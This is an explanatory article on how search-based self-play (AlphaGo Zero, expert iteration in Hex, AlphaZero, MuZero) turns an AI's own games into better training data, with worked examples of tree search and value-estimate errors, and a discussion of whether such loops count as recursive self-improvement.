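# Self-generated training data from search and learned value estimates, and its role in recursive self-improvement

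## Networks that judge, programs that search, and what recursive self-improvement means

In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of human games (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules, began by playing at random, and trained only on its own games. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

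The program is the best-known example of a family of methods that use search to find better decisions than a neural network would make alone, then train the network on those decisions. Developers now apply the same idea to language models, which train on their own checked solutions to math and programming problems. Because each round's network helps produce the training data for the next, some people consider such loops an early form of recursive self-improvement, a process in which improvements to a system make it better at producing further improvements. Others reserve the term for something nobody has built yet.

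### The parts of the program

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to bring the network's outputs closer to chosen targets. AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and returns two outputs, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call p and v in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

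The first output, p, is a probability for each possible move. This is the program's *policy*, the part of a system that sets how likely it is to take each action. Language models also have a policy, which gives a probability for every fragment of text that could come next.

The second output, v, is a single number that estimates the current player's chance of winning. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given position or half-finished solution. It lets a program judge a position without playing the game to the end, but the estimate can be wrong.

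*Search* means trying out several possible continuations before choosing one. AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and replies and explores the branches that look promising more often. The policy narrows down which moves to try, and the value function scores the positions they lead to. During training, the program simulated 1,600 lines of play before each move, taking about 0.4 seconds per move.

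A *reward* is a number that measures how well a learning system did. AlphaGo Zero receives its reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A *verifier* is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether an answer is right. Here, the verifier is the scoring program, which applies the rules of Go to determine who won. Proof checkers and software test suites do the same job in mathematics and code.

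A *training example* pairs an input with the output the network should learn to give. For every position in a game, AlphaGo Zero stores the position s, the move probabilities π from the search, and the eventual winner z. Training then moves the policy p towards π and the value v towards z.

In *self-play*, a system plays against copies of itself. AlphaGo Zero always played both colours with the strongest network it had so far, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. A three-day run produced 4.9 million games.

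People contributed more than the rules of Go. Silver and colleagues list what they built in. The search uses the rules to work out the position after each simulated move, the network's input has the same grid shape as the board, and the training uses the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning. People also designed the learning algorithm, but they supplied no human games or advice on which moves are good.

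### Other kinds of machine-made data

The term "synthetic data" loosely covers anything a machine produced, including data from practices that have little to do with AlphaGo Zero. Search-generated data is distinct because some process has improved on the network's first guess. In Go, the search improves on the network's choice of moves, and the final score improves on its estimates of who is winning.

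Suppose a developer has a language model write a million short essays and adds all of them to the next model's training data, without using search to select better essays or a verifier to remove false ones. The next model learns to imitate the last one, including its mistakes. The equivalent in Go would be to train the policy on its own first-guess moves, which could only teach it to do what it already does.

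In *distillation*, a network learns to reproduce directly what another network, or a slower process, arrived at. Silver and colleagues provide an example, although they do not use the term. They trained four new networks of different designs on a fixed collection of games that AlphaGo Zero had generated through its own search after 72 hours of training, in order to compare the designs. The new networks were learning from a stronger system whose training was finished, and nothing they learned was used to improve the games. AlphaGo Zero's own training step is also a sort of distillation, since its network learns to reproduce the result of a slower search. But that search uses the network itself, so it improves as the network does.

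A model can also rewrite human examples. A developer might take ten thousand worked solutions from mathematics textbooks and have a model restate each in plainer language. This can make the material easier to learn from, but the reasoning is still that of the textbook authors. Similarly, rotating the board of a recorded human game by ninety degrees gives a new picture of the same human decision.

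Developers can mix all of these in one training set, so knowing only that a model "trained on its own data" is not enough to tell where any new skill came from.

### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed

The idea that machines might improve machines is much older than AlphaGo Zero. By 1959, the British statistician I. J. Good had written that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012).

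Good's better-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop this condition, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, keeps it.

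Good's argument depends mainly on its premise about design. By definition, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. The argument does not apply to a machine that surpasses people at only one activity, since it may be useless at design. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good described a feedback process in technological development. Such a process can involve AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware together, and it does not require a program that rewrites its own code.

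Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an AI that improves itself, which he called "seed AI". Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes a 2007 chapter that defines it as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky expected "true" recursive self-improvement only after such a system had reached general intelligence. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the important part of his idea as being that the changes increase the system's capacity to improve, whereas ordinary optimisation only makes it better at its tasks.

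In both Good's and Yudkowsky's accounts, each round of improvement produces a machine that does the next round's work better than its predecessor could. Good's machine builds a successor and Yudkowsky's alters itself, but for most purposes this difference matters less than it seems.

### Repeated and recursive improvement

That last condition is easy to lose sight of, because a system can improve for a very long time without meeting it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give a notation that makes the condition visible. Slightly simplified, one round of improvement is

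Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Φₖ)

Here X is what changes, such as a network, and k counts the rounds. Φ is the feedback, such as test results or the outcomes of games. I is the *improver*, meaning whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes. It may be a training method combined with a data generator and selection rules, or a team of researchers.

If I is the same in every round, a fixed method improves X's skill. This is self-improvement when the system supplies its own data, and it may go very far. It becomes recursive only if the gains in X lead to a better I. A pianist who practises the same way every day will play better by the end of the year. Her progress would be recursive if playing better also taught her better ways to practise.

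Liu and colleagues stress that a process can keep producing better systems with a fixed update strategy, so better systems alone do not show that the process has become better at generating improvements. A second survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) by Wu, Xu and colleagues, likewise holds that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper about robots, makes the distinction measurable. Here J is performance, L is a learner, and P is the procedure that trains L.

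- **Does the system act better?** The learner after training outperforms the learner before: J(L′) > J(L).
- **Does it help a later learner?** Something retained from earlier learning, A, lets the procedure get more out of a fresh learner L₀ than it otherwise would: J(P(L₀; A)) > J(P(L₀)).
- **Does the new procedure teach better?** The revised procedure P′ produces a better learner than the old one did, from the same starting point and with the same resources: J(P′) > J(P).

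### Where AlphaGo Zero falls

AlphaGo Zero learned to play better. Its training system required improvement, since a new network began generating the training games only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the current best network.

The finished program's games would very probably help a later learner as well. An untrained network that received them would study strong play from the first hour, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to begin with random moves. The comparison of four network designs comes close to this experiment, though Silver and colleagues did not train a matching new network without the games. Something similar happened in every round of the original training. Silver and Hassabis write that the quality of the self-play games rose with each iteration and led to more accurate networks. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the result as a system that improves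 its own training input. An earlier project on Atari video games, which Silver and colleagues discuss, also trained a network on the output of a tree search, but the search never used the trained network, so the training data did not improve as the network did.

Whether AlphaGo Zero's training procedure improved during the run depends on whether the current network counts as part of it. The learning algorithm did not change. The formula for the training error, the search rule and the 55 percent threshold stayed the same throughout, and the size of the weight changes followed a standard schedule. An untrained network started on day three, without the earlier games or the trained network, would have learned no faster than the original did. But if the procedure includes the current network, because that network generates the training data, then the procedure improved enormously.

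Before a second, 40-day run, Silver and colleagues used the network from the three-day run to re-tune the search settings with an automatic optimiser. A product of the first run therefore helped shape the method of the second. But any recursion here depended on the researchers, who decided on the re-tuning, carried it out, and doubled the depth of the network at the same time.

Specialists disagree about whether a system with fixed outer rules can count as recursively self-improving. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats systems whose rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay largely fixed as precursors to recursive self-improvement. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) counts a method as recursive if it carries accepted revisions and their history into later generations, even though its outer procedure never changes.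 *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) requires that the system itself revise a component of its learning process, keep it and use it in later learning. AlphaGo Zero's network arguably meets that requirement, because it learns from training data that it helps generate.

Outside the technical literature, the term is used both more broadly and more narrowly. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applies it to all models that can "learn as they go", including AlphaZero, the successor program that also mastered chess. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Cunningham quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic describing a "prosaic" version, which is a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories. A Go program meets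 neither of these last two definitions. It also fails the "hard" definition in the forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, which requires an AI to change more about itself than its weights.

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took the program as evidence for "foom", his word for a very rapid rise in AI capability, but he did not count it as self-improvement. In two years, Go programs had gone from posing no serious challenge to professionals to playing far better than them, and he credited this to people improving and simplifying the architecture. Progress can be fast without being recursive, so the speed of AlphaGo Zero's rise is poor evidence that the process was recursive.

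AlphaGo Zero seems best described as having improved itself repeatedly, with a recursive element in its data but none in its learning method. As it got better at Go, it generated better training games, but it could not improve its learning algorithm, because skill at Go does not help in designing one. Better games do not guarantee faster learning either, since a stronger player needs stronger games just to keep improving. Language models are harder to classify because the skills they practise include writing programs, and AI developers use programs to train language models.

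Can language models that train on their own work, found through search and then checked, get better at producing their successors, or only at the kinds of task they practise? If they can, does each round make the next one easier, or do the gains shrink until progress stops?

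## How search produces better examples than the network could alone

AlphaGo Zero's network can learn from the program's search even though the search uses only the rules of Go and the network's own two outputs.

Search helps because a position is often easier to judge a few moves later. Suppose a move lets the opponent capture a large group of stones six moves later. Without search, the network may rate the move highly, even though it may give a low value to the position after the capture. The search plays out the moves, gets the network's estimate of that later position, and carries the low value back to the original move.

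### One search, step by step

The search builds a tree whose root is the current position. Each branch is a legal move and leads to the position that the move would produce. For every move a in the tree, the program keeps three main numbers:

- P(a), the *prior*, is the probability that the network's policy gives the move before any search.
- N(a), the *visit count*, is the number of simulated lines of play that have gone through the move.
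- Q(a) is the average of the value estimates that those lines have produced.

The search consists of many simulations, each with four steps, which Silver and colleagues describe as follows.

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score (see below), then does the same at the next position, until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. *Expansion.* It adds branches for the legal moves from that position, with the network's priors and visit counts of zero.
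3. *Evaluation.* The network's value function estimates who is winning there. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played each simulated game to the end with a fast, crude policy, but AlphaGo Zero relies on the value function alone.
4. *Backing up.* The program returns along the path to the root. For each move on the path, it raises N by one and includes the new estimate in Q. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the estimate changes sign from one move to the next.

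The score that decides which move to follow is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(a))

The first part, Q(a), favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second part is the exploration term, where ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves from this position and c is a constant that sets how much exploration counts. The term is large for a move with a high prior and few visits. Each visit to a move increases the denominator and so shrinks that move's term, while visits to other moves slowly raise the term again. The priors largely decide where to look early in a search, and the values largely decide later.

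After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into move probabilities, π. During the first 30 moves of a training game, each move's probability is its share of the visits, which gives the games some variety. From then on, the program almost always plays the most visited move. The visit count is more reliable than Q because a move can have a high Q after one overestimate, but it gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high.

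### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), every simulation through A returns a value of 0.2, every one through B returns 0.5, and every one through C would return 0.1. The priors favour A, although B is better. In a real search, the average values would shift as the tree grew deeper.

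Let c be 1. In the formula that Silver and colleagues print, the exploration term is zero for every move until the first visit, so the example uses the form that Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give for AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero. It puts 1 + ΣN under the square root. A move without visits has a Q of zero. Eight simulations then go like this:

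| Simulation | √(1 + ΣN) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.17 | A |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.22 | B |
| 6 | 2.45 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.24 | B |
| 7 | 2.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.26 | B |
| 8 | 2.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.28 | B |

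The search switches from A to B in the fourth simulation. By then A has three visits, so its score is 0.2 + 0.6 × 2 / 4 = 0.5. B has none, so its score is 0 + 0.3 × 2 / 1 = 0.6. Trying B gives a value of 0.5, which raises its score to 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.24 / 2 = 0.84, and B stays ahead for the rest of the search.

The visit counts are 3, 5 and 0, so the target for training the policy is 3/8, 5/8 and 0, or 0.375, 0.625 and 0. A player who chose moves at random according to the network's priors would get an average value of

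0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28

A player who followed the search probabilities would get

0.375 × 0.2 + 0.625 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.3875

That is about half of the way from 0.28 to 0.5, the value of always playing B.

Suppose training makes the network reproduce this target exactly, and the program searches the same position again. The priors are now 0.375, 0.625 and 0. Another eight simulations under the same rule give visits of 1, 7 and 0, and the average value rises to 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.875 × 0.5 = 0.4625. The value is higher because the search starts from better priors.

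Move C received no visits in either round, and its prior was zero after the first, so this search would have missed C even if it were an excellent move.

### What the network learns from a game

Real training doesn't match each target exactly. It reduces an error, or *loss*, over many positions at once:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + w‖θ‖²

The first part is the squared difference between the game's result, z (+1 or −1), and the value estimate, v. If the network estimated 0.28, this part would be (1 − 0.28)² ≈ 0.52 if the player won and (−1 − 0.28)² ≈ 1.64 if the player lost.

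The second part compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the search probabilities, π, and sums over the moves. In the worked example it is −(0.375 × log 0.6 + 0.625 × log 0.3) ≈ 0.94, using natural logarithms. Its lowest possible value, about 0.66, occurs when p matches π exactly. The third part is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from memorising the training games. θ is all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and w is a constant set to 0.0001.

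A game's final result is an unreliable measure of any single position in it. A player may be losing badly on move 50 and still win because the opponent blunders on move 200, in which case the position at move 50 is labeled a win. These errors partly cancel out over many games. Each training step uses 2,048 positions drawn at random from the program's latest 500,000 games.

The procedure resembles *policy iteration*, a method from around 1960 that alternates between estimating how well the current policy does and using those estimates to find a better one. The second step is called *policy improvement*, which means any change that makes a policy do better on average. In AlphaGo Zero, the search improves the policy and the finished games provide the estimates.

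### When search is certain to help

In the worked example, the search improved on the network. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, explain why this should usually happen. They show that the visit shares approximate the solution to a separate mathematical problem, which is to find the move probabilities y that maximise

Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

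The first part is the average value of playing according to y. The second is a penalty for departing from the network's policy p. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The weight λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. The search therefore stays close to p at first and relies more on the values it has found as the number of simulations grows.

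If the values are right, an exact solution to this problem can't be worse than the network's policy. Keeping that policy is always an option and incurs no penalty, so any other y that scores higher after its penalty is subtracted must have a higher average value. In the worked example, taking all three values as known, the exact solution is about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, close to the visit shares of 0.375, 0.625 and 0.

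The guarantee applies to the exact solution, but visit shares only approximate it. Grill and colleagues give three reasons why the approximation is poor after a short search. If the search finds a strong line of play late, the move leading to it needs many more visits before its share reflects its strength. The shares are also coarse, since five simulations can produce only multiples of one fifth. A move with no visits gets a target of zero however good it is, as happened to C.

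To test this, they trained a scaled-down version of MuZero, a later program in the same family, on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 possible actions at each step. They compared the usual visit shares with the exact solution. With five simulations per step, the exact solution did much better. Most of the gain came from using it as the training target, so the weakness of short searches lay mainly in the training examples they gave the network. The two methods became comparable at about 24 simulations and did about equally well at 50.

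Danihelka and colleagues show that a short search can choose worse moves than sampling from the network's priors. In their example, three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling from the priors gives an average value of 0.2. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable moves and plays the better one never tries the third, so it scores 0.

They use this simpler program for clarity, but AlphaZero's own selection rule also fails here, at least without the random noise it adds in training. Its first two simulations also visit the first and second moves, which gives a training target of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A network that learned this target would give zero probability to the third move, the only one that wins. With eight simulations and an exploration constant of 1, the same rule reaches the third move on the fourth simulation and returns to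 it every time after. The three moves then have 2, 1 and 5 visits, and the average value rises from 0.2 to 0.625.

AlphaGo Zero partly guards against overlooking good moves. During training, it replaces a quarter of the prior at the root with random noise, so that the search occasionally visits even moves with low priors. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee improvement either, because noise can worsen a policy that was already optimal.

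Their remedy uses chance more carefully. The program gives each move a score that combines its prior with a random number, so that the top-scoring move is an ordinary random draw from the policy. It searches a few of the top-scoring moves, adds a bonus to each that rises with the value it finds, and plays the move with the highest total. The bonus can change the choice only in favour of a move with an equal or higher value, so on average the program does at least as well as a draw from the policy, again provided the values are right. In the counterexample, two simulations would include the winning move about 49 percent of the time.

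On a small 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, but the modified version learned reliably with two. On the full board, with 400 simulations per move, the modified version did no worse than the ordinary one. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move, more than four times the 362 possible moves on a full board (counting a pass), so it was well outside the range where these failures occur.

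### How much the search added in Go

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that program 100–0. A 40-day run produced 29 million games, and the resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used much the same method but had first learned from human games.

After the longer run, Silver and colleagues also tested the network without search, having it play the move to which it assigned the highest probability. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games, the network rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search, a gain of 2,130 points.

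This somewhat overstates the gap between the network and its training examples, because the search ran for five seconds per move in this tournament but only about 0.4 seconds in training. Even so, the network clearly did not learn everything the search could do. It has to judge every position in a single pass, whereas the search can run thousands of evaluations for one position.

The network had still learned a great deal. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network rated within 100 points of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan's rating of 3,144 relied on search and 176 graphics processors.

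Generating the examples took far more computation than learning from them. If games averaged 200 moves, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run needed about 1.6 trillion simulations, each with roughly one network evaluation. Training used about 1.4 billion positions, roughly a thousandth of the number of evaluations.

### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber, three researchers in London, developed the same method independently. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), they call it *expert iteration*. The method repeatedly uses the current network to search for better answers, then trains the network on those answers. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The first version of their paper appeared before the AlphaGo Zero paper, but after DeepMind had submitted that paper to a journal.

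They worked with Hex on a 9×9 board of hexagonal cells, where two players place stones and each tries to connect two opposite edges. They estimated that they used about 100,000 times less computation than DeepMind. At this scale they could measure the two halves of the loop separately, which makes their results especially useful for understanding how the loop works.

They began with the learning step. The first expert was a plain tree search with no neural network, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. They trained a network on 100,000 of its moves, then on three more batches of the same size. Playing without search, the finished network matched the expert it was trained on, winning 87 of 162 games against it.

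Guiding the search with the network's first guesses produced a new expert that beat the plain search in 97 percent of games, even though consulting the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search helped far less, giving it a win rate of only 56 percent against the original.

Repeating the two steps produced networks that, without any search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. Anthony and colleagues write that the speed of learning depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, which limits the apprentice's gain in one round, and on how close the new apprentice comes to the expert. The loop stalls if the search doesn't improve on the network, because the network then has nothing to learn, or if the network can't imitate the search, because the next search then has no better starting point.

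They also compared two training targets. One network learned only which move the search chose, and another learned the share of visits the search gave each move. The two were almost equally good at predicting the search's choice, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so a network that learns from them can concentrate on decisions where a mistake matters more. AlphaGo Zero also trains on visit shares.

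Expert iteration also learned faster than REINFORCE and reached a higher level. REINFORCE is an older method in which a network plays without searching and is trained to make the winning side's moves more likely. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a Hex program with many specialised, hand-written techniques, in 75.3 percent of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and in 59.3 percent when MoHex ran ten times as many. The researchers could not test against a newer version of MoHex, which was about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board, so they describe their program only as competitive with the best.

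### From Go to chess, shogi and Atari

AlphaZero applied the same loop to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network for each game but used nearly identical settings for all three. They removed the tricks that depended on the symmetry of the Go board and had the value function predict the expected result, because chess games can end in draws.

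AlphaZero also dropped the test that a new network had to pass before it could generate games. It keeps a single network, updates it continually, and always uses the latest version. Anthony and colleagues had also found such tests unnecessary in Hex. Without a test, a bad update can produce bad games, but the program still improved in these experiments.

AlphaZero needed four hours of training to overtake the chess program Stockfish, less than two to overtake the shogi program Elmo, and eight to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated the games while 64 trained the networks. In matches of 100 games each, the fully trained AlphaZero lost none to Stockfish, lost eight to Elmo, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions per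 second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, but its network compensated by directing the search to the most promising moves.

All of these programs used the rules of the game to work out exactly what position each move in the search would lead to. MuZero's search doesn't use the rules. It uses a network with three parts, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The first part turns what the program observes, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third produces a policy and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaGo Zero's network does from a board. Monte Carlo tree search runs entirely on these predictions.

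Training compares the network's predictions with the search probabilities, values and rewards over five steps of real play. The hidden state can represent the game in any way that gets those predictions right, so it doesn't have to resemble the board.

In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero. Its learned model also worked well in much longer searches than those used in training, up to ten seconds per move compared with about a tenth of a second. In a set of 57 Atari video games, it achieved the best average score of any program up to then. But after training, search improved play much less in Atari than in Go. Performance rose only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100, and MuZero played well even when it followed the policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its model was less accurate for the video games, and that the policy had by then learned most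 of what search could add.

Search can still matter for training when it adds little to the finished player. When the researchers replaced MuZero's training method in Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience without search, the new version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. MuZero learned an effective policy for the game with a search of only six simulations per move during training, though it did far better with more. Danihelka and colleagues later found that MuZero failed to learn the game with four or fewer.

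Another version of MuZero searched positions from old games again with the latest network, which gave new training targets without new play. The same games can therefore yield better examples as the network improves. When programs were limited to 200 million frames of each Atari game, this version's median score was 731 percent of a human tester's, compared with 431 percent for the best earlier method.

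### The conditions that Go supplies

Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole state of the game. The textbook *Learning to Play* limits its claim of learning and reasoning beyond the human level to "the narrow domain of combinatorial board games". Such games have several features that most other tasks lack.

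Go has exact rules, so a search can look many moves ahead without building up errors in the predicted position, though an error in the value estimate can still mislead it. MuZero shows that a program can learn a good enough substitute for the rules, at least in games.

Go is also easy to simulate. A computer can play millions of games, and each mistake wastes only computing time. MuZero can search without a simulator, but it still learned from real play, including 20 billion frames of Atari games in its main experiment. A program that had to learn from surgical operations or a company's yearly results could not collect nearly as much experience.

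The moves are also easy to list. A player never has more than 362 options, and a search of 1,600 simulations can look at many of them. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* that many real problems have too many possible actions to list, or a continuous range of them, as when a robot can turn a joint by any angle. In such cases, a program can search only a sample of the actions. Hubert and colleagues developed a version of MuZero that does this, but its improvement depends on having good actions in the sample.

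Every game of Go also has a definite result, although the researchers had to choose rules that guaranteed one. Human players often stop once they agree on who owns which territory, and the usual scoring rules are not well defined if a game ends before the borders are settled. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with stricter rules that a program can always apply, and with a limit of 722 moves per game. To save time, it also resigned games that it considered lost based on its own value estimates. As a check, it played a tenth of its games to the end regardless, and it adjusted its threshold for resigning so that fewer than 5 percent of resignations were in games it could have won.

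Finally, self-play always provides an opponent of equal strength. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game, so the results don't show which of the beginner's moves were better. When the two sides are evenly matched, a slightly better move can change who wins. AlphaGo Zero had an evenly matched opponent on the first day, when both sides played at random, and on the fortieth, when no human could have given it a close game. Most tasks have no opponent, so their difficulty doesn't rise automatically as the learner improves. The Atari games have none either, but they award points along the way, and these distinguished better play from worse long before MuZero could play well.

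## How learned value estimates work and how their errors spread

Proofs that search improves a policy assume the search uses correct values. In practice, a network learns the values from experience and gets some of them wrong. The harm an error causes depends largely on what the network learns from.

### Learning from results and from later estimates

AlphaGo Zero trains its value function on the final outcome of each game, which is certain but says little about any one position.

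The alternative is *bootstrapping*, which corrects an estimate towards a later estimate. The simplest version looks one step ahead:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate for the current position and V(s′) the estimate for the next one, both from the same player's point of view. r is any reward received between them, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction. If V(s) is 0.2, V(s′) is 0.6, r is 0 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.24. The last position has no successor, so its estimate moves towards the actual reward.

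This means that real results enter at the end of the game and work their way back. Suppose the same three positions lead to a win in every game, all three estimates start at 0, and α is 0.5:

| After game | First position | Second position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Training on final outcomes with the same α would have raised all three estimates to 0.5 after one game. Bootstrapping is slower here, but luck distorts its estimates less. When a losing player wins because the opponent blunders late, training on the outcome raises the estimate for every earlier position. Bootstrapping moves each estimate only toward the next position's estimate, so the early ones barely change.

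Bootstrapping also lets a program learn before a long task has ended. In Atari games, MuZero trains its value function to predict the points scored over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows.

An early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the 1990s. "TD" stands for temporal difference, a class of methods that learn from the difference between successive estimates. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from 400 games that he played against himself, and reached an intermediate level. TD-Gammon instead learned by playing against itself. By 1993 it had played 1.5 million games and was only slightly weaker than the best human players. Experts later adopted some of its unconventional openings.

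### What a value function buys

As in AlphaGo Zero, a value function lets a search stop early instead of playing every simulated line to the end of the game.

A learned value estimate also helps assign credit to single steps. A game of 200 moves produces only one result, which doesn't show which moves decided it. If a player's estimated value is 0.4 before a move and −0.3 after the opponent's reply, that move was probably a mistake, even if the player went on to win. Developers use the same idea to score the individual steps of a mathematical solution.

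### How one wrong value spreads

In the earlier example of a position with three moves, the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search found values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose that B's true value is 0, because the opponent has a strong reply that the network misjudges.

The search runs exactly as before, since it sees only the estimates, and the network again learns to play A and B with probabilities of 0.375 and 0.625. The true average value of its play falls from

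0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.13

to

0.375 × 0.2 + 0.625 × 0 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.075

or about 0.08. By the program's own estimates, its play has improved:

| Policy | Average by the network's estimates | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| After one round of training | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| After two rounds | 0.46 | 0.03 |

Bootstrapping would also spread the error to earlier positions. A program that trained its value function on the search's results would raise its estimate for the position before this one, then for the one before that, and so begin to steer towards a position it should avoid.

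Real game results can stop the error from spreading. After one round of training, the program plays B in most of its games. If its opponents find the strong reply, those games average 0, and training on them lowers the estimate for B. But the policy takes longer to recover. Even if the estimate for B has fallen to 0, another search of eight simulations, starting from the distorted probabilities, divides its visits equally between A and B. That raises the true average only to 0.1, still below the original 0.13, so the program needs more rounds of training.

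### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Search can turn random errors into a consistent bias. Suppose ten moves are equally good, and the network's estimate for each has a normally distributed random error that averages zero. The highest of the ten estimates will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With two moves the figure is about 0.6, and with a hundred it is about 2.5. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

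Q-learning, the older method used for comparison in the MuZero paper, is especially prone to overestimation because it moves each estimate towards the highest estimate at the next step. If there are ten equally good options at every step and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate one step back is too high by about 0.15. If each further step adds new errors of the same size, the estimate is too high by about 0.31 two steps back and 0.46 three steps back. A common remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two separate estimates and uses one to choose the option and the other to value it. An option overestimated by the first is unlikely to be equally overestimated by the second.

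AlphaGo Zero's search averages the values it finds, which reduces overestimation. But it most often returns to the moves that look best, so overestimated values still get more weight in its averages.

Real outcomes correct overestimates better than underestimates. A program plays the moves it overrates, so the results can correct those estimates, but it avoids the moves it underrates and gets few results for them. This is one reason AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to its move choices during training.

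Self-play also fails to correct errors that both players share. Suppose White has a large group of stones that Black could capture, but neither side sees this because both use the same network. If White wins, the scoring program correctly records the win, and the network learns that White's position was strong, even though the win depended on Black having the same blind spot.

### The attacks on KataGo

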